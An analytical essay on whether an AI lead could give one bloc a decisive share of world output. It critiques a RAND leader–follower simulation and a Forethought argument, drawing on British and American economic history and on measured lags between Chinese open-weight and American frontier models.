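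Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology (a positive $\lambda_x$). Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two by the development flywheel alone, because expanding deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage first. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

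### How far the assumptions decide the result

The same summary cites these frequencies as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That is hard to accept because he drew $\lambda_x$ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of draws are positive, and in those runs technology reinforces itself from the outset. The results look very different when split by the sign of $\lambda_x$. The totals in the column headings are those expected from an even draw, so the percentages are approximate.

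| Outcome after 20 years | Self-reinforcing technology (about 2,500 runs) | Technology gap closes by itself (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold income gap | 78 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Diverging, below a hundredfold | 22 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Converging | none | 56 per cent |

The overall figure of one half mostly reflects how often the simulation assumes self-reinforcement. Someone who gave that assumption a 10 per cent chance, and accepted everything else, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases. With a 50 per cent chance, they would expect one in about 42 per cent. Sytsma does not present the ranges as probabilities, and he warns against reading the results as forecasts. The results show that a hundredfold gap is possible but uncommon in the model without self-improving AI.

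The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after copying. The result is 0.53 a year, which he rounds down. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research. Since $\lambda_x$ stays constant throughout a run, using such a value implies that the follower doesn't automate its own research for 20 years.

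The estimate is also the amount by which the logarithmic gap grows each year, but in the model $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing gap. The two give the same result only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that ratio the model understates the effect that Sytsma estimated, and above it the model overstates the effect, increasingly so as the gap grows.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario in which neither leading bloc could sustain accelerating AI progress alone, but the transfer of advances between them makes it possible. A leader that cut off its rival in this scenario would also lose the acceleration. The scenario is illustrative and its numbers don't describe any actual country, but it shows that rapid self-improvement does not have to widen the gap between blocs.

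Even at −0.30, the lower limit of the range, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma bases that limit on studies of how quickly research results lose their value, which is at best an indirect measure of how quickly a rival can copy AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a much faster rate in another leader–follower model, built to study agreements to pause AI development. In that model, the follower starts six months behind, and copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month. Copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months.

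In RAND's terms, that rate of copying is a $\lambda_x$ of about −1.28. The stable-gap case would then converge even with plentiful hardware, since 0.08 is less than 0.19. In the flywheel case, the gap would still widen with plentiful hardware (0.81 against 0.26) but would close once hardware became scarce (0.09 against 0.13). The comparison is loose because Gan measures AI capability on his own index, while Sytsma's variable covers technology in the whole economy. Gan also chose his rate to fit a published scenario rather than measuring it. But the model's result in both cases depends on how fast copying is, and RAND's range excludes any speed that halves the technology gap in less than two years.

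### What a follower could do

For the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma also tested whether the follower could have prevented it by acting once the gap was fivefold. With equal populations, the leader already has 83 per cent of total income by then, so the follower is acting too late to prevent a majority and can at most stop it from becoming a near-monopoly.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains it needs to build more infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Each policy has weak, medium and strong versions. The table shows the percentage of these runs in which the policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

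| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The second column is based on only about 80 runs. In some of the runs counted as successes, the policy may only have delayed a hundredfold gap until after the simulation ended, since the runs in this column typically reached that gap in year 14 or 15 without any policy. But under strong denial, 86 per cent of them ended below a fiftyfold gap, so the policy slowed the leader considerably in most cases.

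In the development flywheel case, for example, strong denial reduces $\beta$ and $\mu$ by 30 per cent and makes the technology and hardware gaps close somewhat faster. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the test are 0.0441 and 0.0416. The lead still widens, but the logarithmic gap would take more than a century to double instead of four and a half years. A follower can therefore avoid a hundredfold gap within any period that a government plans for, even if the lead keeps widening.

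An economic advantage is decisive only if the follower's feasible policies cannot restore the balance. If strong denial is feasible, the follower could have avoided most of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology, even after the leader was five times as rich, so it is doubtful that those gaps were decisive at that point. But strong denial may not be feasible. To deny the leader chips or machines, the follower must control something that the leader cannot soon replace, and governments have so far used such controls mainly to hold back a country that was behind.

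The tested policies fail against self-reinforcing technology partly because their assumed effects are small. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, but the simulation includes values up to 0.50, so the technology gap still reinforces itself in most of these runs. A policy that lowered $\lambda_x$ much further, such as obtaining the leader's AI software and running it at home, might do far better, but neither tested package includes anything like that.

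Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for self-reinforcing technology. There, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if it starts early enough, but in only 11.5 per cent if it starts once the gap is fivefold. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, so a follower could wait a little for better evidence.

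### Catch-up, trade and human work

The model's constant parameters make unlimited divergence possible. If $\lambda_x$ is 0.2, the technology gap reinforces itself at the same rate whether the leader is twice or a thousand times as advanced as the follower. But a follower that is further behind has more to copy, so it may catch up faster. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, fewer conditions would lead to divergence, and the remaining cases would settle at "a very large, but finite, gap".

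The size of the gap depends on how quickly $\lambda_x$ falls as the gap widens, which he does not estimate. Suppose that $\lambda_x$ starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of the logarithmic gap. Ignoring deployment, the technology gap then stops growing at 2 units, or about sevenfold. If $\lambda_x$ falls by only 0.04 per unit, the gap stops growing at 5 units, or about 150-fold. With the sevenfold gap, the leader would not have a near-monopoly if the blocs had equal populations, and a leader with 4 per cent of the world's people would not have a majority.

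The historical evidence on catch-up is mixed. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compares two patterns using productivity data from many countries between 1960 and 1995. In the first, every follower gains on the leader. In the second, which fits the data better, a country with too small a capital stock can fall further behind. China or the European Union would be less at risk of this than countries with the smallest capital stocks, unless an AI leader had already left them very far behind.

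The model has no trade. Both blocs produce the same single good, so neither can gain from exchange, and a bloc that makes a hundred times as much is a hundred times as rich. With many goods, the price of whatever AI made abundant would probably fall relative to food, land and other things that stayed scarce. The follower could then buy some of the leader's output cheaply, and the income gap would be smaller than the gap in quantities. Sytsma also notes that importing AI-intensive products might benefit the follower while weakening its reasons to develop its own. Trade could therefore narrow or widen the long-run gap.

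The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which removes the weak links that many economists expect to limit growth. In an appendix Sytsma relaxes this. Let $\eta a$ be the amount of AI labour per person, measured in human workers, and $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between the two. A 1 per cent increase in AI labour then raises total effective labour by this fraction of 1 per cent:

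$$\frac{(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}{1+(\eta a)^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

He concludes that the fraction approaches one as AI labour grows, which would restore the original results, but this holds only if $\sigma$ is above 1. With an elasticity of one half, $\epsilon$ is −1, and the fraction falls to a tenth with nine AI workers per person and to a hundredth with 99. Extra deployment then adds almost nothing to the leader's income. The published estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on are all below 1. AI that could do every human task would, however, be a perfect substitute by definition. But if a few tasks remain that only people can do, the case for a hundredfold gap is much weaker than the appendix suggests.

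Sytsma is inconsistent about whether such a gap would be permanent. He writes at one point that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent", and at another that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent because conditions can change. His equations put no upper limit on technology, so the leader never reaches technological maturity. If the leader did reach it and the follower caught up in technology, the other gaps in the model would also shrink over the parameter ranges he uses, because the leader could not buy enough new hardware with income from hardware alone to keep its lead.

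## Britain after 1800 and the United States after 1945

The outcome of RAND's simulation depends on how quickly the follower copies the leader, and nobody has measured that speed for an economy run by AI. Past leaders offer some evidence. Britain led the world in technology from the late eighteenth century and the United States from the middle of the twentieth, while other countries tried to catch up. Neither ever produced half of the world's output, but Davidson still treats Britain's rise as a reason to think a lead in AI could take the United States past that share.

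### Shares of output and manufacturing

The usual source for output before modern statistics is the economic historian Angus Maddison, who measured it at constant purchasing power. These shares are national output divided by the world total in his *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* (2001). Western Europe includes Britain.

| Share of world output (per cent) | Britain | United States | Western Europe | Japan | China |
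|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 17.9 | 3.1 | 25.0 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 23.6 | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| 1870 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 33.6 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| 1913 | 8.3 | 19.1 | 33.5 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1973 | 4.2 | 22.0 | 25.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 1998 | 3.3 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 7.7 | 11.5 |

In the table, Britain's share peaks at 9 per cent in 1870 and the American share at 27 per cent in 1950. The largest share is China's in 1820, when its economy was six times the size of Britain's. But China's output in 1950 was only 5 per cent higher than in 1820, so its size did not make it grow faster. In Davidson's equation, Britain's better methods gave it a much higher $k$, which more than made up for its smaller economy.

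The early figures are rough, and later researchers have revised them. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden examine how the choice of price benchmark changes estimates of historical incomes. A different benchmark could move these shares by a few percentage points, but Britain would still be far from a majority.

Both countries had a larger share of world manufacturing than of world output. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives figures showing this, which match the historian Paul Bairoch's estimates.

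| Share of world manufacturing (per cent) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Europe as a whole | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |

In Bairoch's series, the American share rises to 32 per cent in 1913, peaks at about 45 per cent in 1953 and falls back to near 32 per cent in 1980. Britain's share falls to 14 per cent in 1913 and 4 per cent in 1980.

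Around 1860 Britain produced about half of the world's iron and coal, and in 1950 American factories built about three quarters of the world's motor vehicles. But Britain still accounted for only about a tenth of world output in 1860, because most of the world's people worked on farms. Britain bought much of its food and cotton from these farmers in exchange for manufactured goods.

### Did America make half of world output in 1945?

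Maddison's estimates make it hard to believe the common claim in popular histories that the United States produced half of the world's output in 1945. His table has no figure for that year, but we can work back from 1950. Suppose that war production put American output in 1945 a tenth above its 1950 level. If that was half of the world's output, the rest of the world's output must have grown by more than 19 per cent a year to reach its 1950 level. Growth that fast is not believable, since much of the rest of the world, including Latin America and most of Africa, had little war damage to repair. If the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent a year instead, the American share in 1945 was about 35 per cent.

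Exchange rates could account for most of the remaining difference. Stonenews' *The World's Largest Economies, Sized by GDP, 1970-2020* puts the American share in 1970 at 31.4 per cent at market rates. Maddison's purchasing-power figure for 1973 is 22 per cent. If market rates raised the American share as much in earlier years, 27 per cent in 1950 would become about 38 per cent at market rates, and 35 per cent in 1945 would become about 46 per cent.

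The United States may therefore have produced close to half of world output at market rates in 1945, when the war had devastated its competitors. It also produced close to half of the world's manufactured goods, and people who repeat the claim may have that figure in mind. Measured by the quantity of goods and services produced, its share of world output was nearer a third, and within five years it was little more than a quarter.

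### The eightfold rise

Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution", and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He measures Britain's rise from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, according to a footnote in the Forethought essay. Maddison's figures also show an eightfold rise, from 1500 to 1870, when Britain's share was 9.1 per cent.

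But the Industrial Revolution began around 1760. Britain's share had already grown two and a half times between 1500 and 1700, before the country had cotton mills or steam-powered factories. The share tripled from 1700 to 1870, and rose by about three quarters from 1820 to 1870. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the centre that maintains Maddison's data, the world economy started to accelerate only after 1820. Most of the four centuries Davidson counts came before 1820.

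Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, which turns 1:3 into 8:3 and raises the American share from 25 per cent to about 73 per cent. Multiplying the ratio is the right way to carry over a gap in growth rates, since a 25 per cent share can't grow eightfold. The result depends heavily on the starting date and on how one measures output today.

| Period of Britain's rise | Growth in its ratio to the rest | United States, from 25 per cent | China, from 20 per cent | United States, from 15 per cent |
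|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.7 times | 74 | 68 | 61 |
| 1700–1870 | 3.4 times | 53 | 46 | 37 |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 38 | 31 | 24 |

The last three columns give the share of world output that each country would reach. Maddison's data are adjusted for purchasing power, so the comparable starting shares are 20 per cent for China and 15 per cent for the United States. From those shares, neither country reaches a majority unless the count begins before 1700.

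Another problem with the comparison is that the United States would start from the relative productivity at which Britain's rise ended. Between 1500 and 1870, Britain's share of world population grew by a factor of about 2.7, on Maddison's population estimates, and its output per person relative to the world average grew by a factor of about 2.9. AI workers might substitute for the population growth. But the average Briton in 1870 produced between three and four times the world average, and the average American already does so today at purchasing-power parity.

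In 1820, Britain could also sell its cloth and iron to a world economy 18 times the size of its own. A country with half of world output has a foreign market no larger than its own economy, so it would have to rely mostly on domestic demand to increase its share further.

Britain's share of world output also rose slowly. Even between 1820 and 1870, its economy grew only about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. At that pace, the United States would need almost 90 years to go from 26 per cent of world output to half. Davidson expects AI to make such a rise much faster, but he bases this on his growth model, and the British case doesn't support it.

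Some historical multiples are much larger. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's grew twentyfold between 1820 and 1950, largely because immigrants settled a continent. A country that starts with 25 per cent of world output would reach 87 per cent if its ratio grew as much. The settlement of the American West is a poor basis for forecasting an AI lead, and it is hard to see why Britain's multiple would be a better one.

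### How Britain's lead eroded

Parliament tried to keep British methods at home. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, and artisans who ignored an order to return could forfeit their property and their status as British subjects. From 1774 Parliament banned exports of textile machinery, and later acts extended the ban to plans, models and metalworking tools.

Neither ban worked well. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a German merchant, obtained the design of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine and opened a mill near Düsseldorf in the 1780s, about 15 years after Arkwright patented it. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorised how the machines worked, sailed to America in 1789 disguised as a farm worker, and had copies running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, built wool-spinning machines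 in what is now Belgium from 1799, and his son John later made steam engines and iron there. Smugglers shipped machines in pieces under false labels.

Parliament let artisans leave Britain freely from 1824. From 1825, officials could license exports of some banned machines, and the remaining ban ended in 1843. By then British machine makers wanted foreign orders, and foreign workshops could make many of the machines.

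Countries that followed Britain took much longer to build an industrial economy than to copy a machine. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reproduces Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, but describes the data as far from perfect.

| Industrial output per person | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
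| Belgium | 10 | 14 | 28 | 43 | 56 | 88 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| United States | 9 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| China | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Britain's lead over Germany widened from twofold in 1800 to more than fourfold in 1860, then shrank to 1.4-fold by 1913. In 1860, 17 years after the last ban ended, the lead was larger than it had been while the bans were in force. Other countries still took decades to absorb know-how they could legally buy, because they also needed railways, coal, engineers and customers. The bans probably contributed little to Britain's lead.

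In 1860 Belgium had reached the level that Britain had passed in about 1832, a lag of 28 years. In 1913 it had reached Britain's level of about 1881, a lag of 32 years. Although the lag had not shrunk, Britain's lead had fallen from 2.3-fold to 1.3-fold because British growth had slowed. Davidson applies the same arithmetic in reverse, arguing that if the leader's growth speeds up, a constant lag produces a widening gap.

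The United States overtook Britain. Between 1870 and 1913, American output grew by about 3.9 per cent a year and British output by 1.9. British savers financed some of this American growth by investing heavily in railways there. A country can lose its lead even if it keeps its position in the industry that made it rich. *British Economic Growth and Development* argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain more through workers leaving farming and through gains in services than through any change in relative productivity in manufacturing.

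### How America's share fell

Britain had tried to stop its competitors from learning its methods, but after 1945 the United States paid for its competitors to learn because it wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. Under the Marshall Plan it gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly as grants. That was perhaps 2 to 3 per cent of the recipients' income a year, which helped them import food, fuel and machinery but was far too little to rebuild a continent. The programme also brought thousands of European managers, engineers and trade unionists to the United States to see how its factories worked.

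American companies also sold their technology. The manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T licensed the transistor to anyone who would pay an advance of $25,000. A small Tokyo firm that later renamed itself Sony took a licence in 1953 and was selling transistor radios two years later. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had to approve such licences, and used that power to hold down what Japanese firms paid.

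On Maddison's figures, the American share of world output fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1950 and 1973, while Japan's rose by 4.7. American output grew by 3.9 per cent a year, Japanese output by 9.3 and world output by 4.9. Western European output grew by 4.8 per cent a year, so the region's share barely changed. Much of Europe's rebound from the war had come before 1950, however, and that rebound probably explains most of the fall in the American share from its 1945 level.

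Between 1973 and 1998, China's share of world output rose by 7 percentage points, but the American share hardly changed. Western Europe lost 5 points, and the countries of the former Soviet Union lost 6. A country can therefore catch up without reducing the leader's share. Since 1998 the American share has fallen, to 14.6 per cent in 2025 according to the IMF. Newer price comparisons account for part of that fall, and faster growth in Asia accounts for much of the rest.

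The United States did withhold technology from the Soviet bloc, coordinating controls on strategic exports with its allies from 1950. The territory of the Soviet Union produced 9.6 per cent of world output in 1950 and 9.4 per cent in 1973, so a generation of partial controls did not noticeably reduce its share. The share fell to 3.4 per cent only after the centrally planned economy had stagnated and the Soviet state had collapsed. This is weak evidence about the effect of withholding AI completely, because the controls were narrow and the Soviet Union bought whole factories from the West, including a car plant from Fiat.

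These decades also bear on Forethought's idea that a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else. In 1950 the United States, Western Europe, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan produced 60 per cent of world output. They traded freely with one another by the standards of the time and led in almost every technology, but by 1998 their share had fallen to 53 per cent. Growth was not accelerating with size, so Davidson's equation did not apply, but the case shows that a bloc with most of the world's output and better technology has no general tendency to increase its share.

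### Whether automation would end catch-up growth

The histories of Japan and China may be a poor guide if machines do all the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would slow or end catch-up between countries. Poor countries have caught up, they write, because they had plenty of labour that they used badly, and imported equipment and know-how quickly made it more productive. If robots can replace that labour, a country gains nothing from having a lot of it.

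A textbook production function shows why. Let output $Y$ depend on technology $A$, capital $K$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Suppose two countries have the same technology and the same number of workers, but one has an eighth of the other's capital. If output is proportional to the cube root of capital, the poorer country produces half as much, so its output per machine is four times as high. If both save the same fraction of their output, the poorer country's capital grows four times as fast before wear and tear, and the gap closes.

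With full automation, capital does the work of labour too, and the equation becomes

$$Y = A\,K$$

The country with an eighth of the capital now produces an eighth as much. A machine produces the same amount in both countries, so if both save the same share of their income, they grow at the same rate and the eightfold gap remains. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, countries' incomes per person would stay in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

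Shares of world output would therefore stay fixed. Suppose that an American lead in AI raises $A$ at home and the United States grows 30 percentage points faster than everyone else for four years, until the others have copied everything. Its share rises from 26 per cent to about 54. Under the first equation, the followers would then grow faster and regain much of their lost share. Under the second, copying would stop the gap from widening but would not close it, so the United States would keep its majority after its technical lead had ended.

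That result would not hold if countries saved at different rates. In an automated economy, growth is roughly proportional to the share of output a country reinvests, so a country that saved 40 per cent would grow about twice as fast as one that saved 20 per cent. China currently saves more than 40 per cent of its output and the United States less than 20 per cent. If those rates persisted after automation and both countries had the same AI, China's output would rise relative to that of the United States every year.

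Trammell and Patel also make an exception for countries rich in the natural resources that an automated economy needs. They expect this exception to stay small for a long time, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. But they think this share would presumably approach 100 per cent near technological maturity. Capital would then face diminishing returns again, because land and energy would be scarce instead of labour. A country that had kept its majority only because catch-up growth had stopped could then lose it to any follower with more land and sunlight.

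### What copying contributed

How much of past catch-up would survive automation depends on how much of it came from better methods. In Japan, for example, output grew 7.7-fold between 1950 and 1973. Assuming its workforce grew by half, the first equation implies that without better technology its capital would have had to grow about 200-fold, or 26 per cent a year. Its capital grew far more slowly than that. Japan grew mainly because it used its workers and machines in better ways, many of them learned from abroad.

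Not all of that gain would be available to an automated follower. When a farmer's son took a job in a car factory, his output rose even though neither the farm nor the factory had changed its methods, and the equation counts this as better technology. This kind of gain depended on under-used labour, as did much of the American and German gain on Britain. So Trammell and Patel are right about more of catch-up growth than capital's contribution alone would suggest. But the transistor licence, the study tours and Brügelmann's stolen design worked by transferring knowledge, which a follower with robots could use just as well as one with workers, and perhaps faster, since it would not have to train anyone.

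The value of this knowledge depends on when it arrives. At 2 per cent annual growth, a lag of 30 years, about the same as Belgium's, leaves the leader 1.8 times as rich as the follower. At 30 per cent, the same lag would leave the leader about 2,600 times as rich. To keep the ratio at 1.8, the follower would have to cut its lag to a little over two years. In the central scenario modelled in *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, late adoption of advanced AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they could have been.

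The main dispute in the comments on the Forethought essay is whether lags would shrink as growth accelerated. One reader argues that they would not. If progress in the leading country ran at a hundred times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replies that AI that speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with clues. The reader answers that the lagging countries would have worse AI, or none.

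Davidson accepts that a follower might be too slow to keep up during a software intelligence explosion. He estimates that a six-month lead might then be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. But he expects followers to have almost equally good AI once the explosion is over. If factories and robots take many more years to multiply, followers would still have time to catch up. History supports him on one point, because Belgium and Germany took far longer to build up industry than to copy the machines. A similar delay would hold back the leader too, if it had to build most of its industry after inventing the technology.

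Many countries never caught up. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than 30 times as wealthy in 1950. Poor countries had plenty of cheap labour throughout, and British firms could export any machine after 1843. India, under British rule, had modern cotton mills from the 1850s, yet its industrial output per person was lower in 1913 than in 1800. In a study of industrialisation in poorer countries, Bénétrix and co-authors find that less industrialised countries tended to catch up in manufacturing only between 1920 and 1990, and fastest between 1950 and 1973. Cheap labour and access to machines were therefore not enough to produce the kind of catch-up growth that automation might end, which also required schools, investment and a government able and willing to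 pursue it.

The leader's share of world output depends most on whether the large followers catch up. Africa's failure to catch up made almost no difference to the American share, because Africa produced only 3.6 per cent of world output in 1950 and 3.1 per cent in 1998. China and India mattered far more. Their combined share fell from 49 per cent in 1820 to less than 9 per cent in 1950, which left more for the industrial countries. The share of Western Europe and the countries its emigrants had settled, including the United States, rose from about 26 per cent to 57 per cent. Although the two largest economies barely grew for 130 years, no single country gained a majority, because too many others had industrialised.

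## How quickly followers have matched frontier AI since 2023

Followers have so far needed only months to match leading AI models. Britain's followers could copy its machines in a few years but needed decades to build up the industries that used them. Evaluators usually measure the lag in AI by checking how long ago the leader released a model as good as the follower's newest one. The followers in these comparisons are mostly Chinese companies, and their best models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's servers.

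Openly released models also help countries that didn't develop them. A German or Indian company with enough computing power can run the best open model, so it need never be further behind the frontier than that model is, even if nobody in its own country develops AI.

### Months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and later a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results, including an October 2026 result on cyber skills.

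| Follower's models | Skills | Evaluator | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

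Epoch's figures are the lowest partly because its test is lenient. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open model counts as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resampled versions of the data. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag in 2026 would be six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

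CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares a Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was about as good as GPT-5, then eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5, and 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can tune their models to published tests, so private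 tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work. Private tests can still exaggerate the lag if evaluators rent an open model from a company that runs it badly, but CAISI ran the model itself.

*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent gap is in scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek reached 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. It can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores rise. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

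Most of the other evidence suggests that followers lag by about half a year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. The lag may grow to nine months as export controls and efforts to stop copying take effect, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

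All these figures measure past lags, so we can't tell from them how long a follower will need to match the leader's newest model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already at 60.

Some advances have taken followers much longer to match than others. Open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had not matched these jumps three months later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed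 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

### How followers catch up

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows that a follower may need little information to match a frontier model. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that works through a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI published a graph showing that results improved when the model had more time to work, but it kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users. Forethought argues that even this announcement made such models much easier to reproduce, because other companies now knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved.

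DeepSeek gave one of its own language models mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce the better ones. This training alone raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 15.6 to 71 per cent in a school mathematics competition. DeepSeek published the method and released the weights of R1, so other followers could copy both.

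DeepSeek's paper also reports that a smaller model did better when trained on a finished model's solutions than when trained by trial and error. The smaller model solved 47 per cent of the competition problems after the same kind of trial-and-error training, and 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written with the help of R1.

The second method is distillation. A company sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It needs access to the stronger model, but not the other company's weights or methods. The copy learns mainly the skills the questions covered.

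Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that web pages in their training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Since o1's full reasoning was hidden, distillation probably explains only part of R1's success.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. A distilled model could hardly learn skills that the public version of the original refuses to use. But the results are weak evidence, because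 a model can be poor at hacking for many other reasons, and Kimi K3 was still better at it than GLM-5.2.

A congressional investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data for training Chinese ones. If so, blocking distillation would lengthen China's lag. But a company that sells its AI to the public can't easily tell a customer who wants answers from one who is collecting them for training. R1 also suggests that a capable follower can make considerable progress without such answers.

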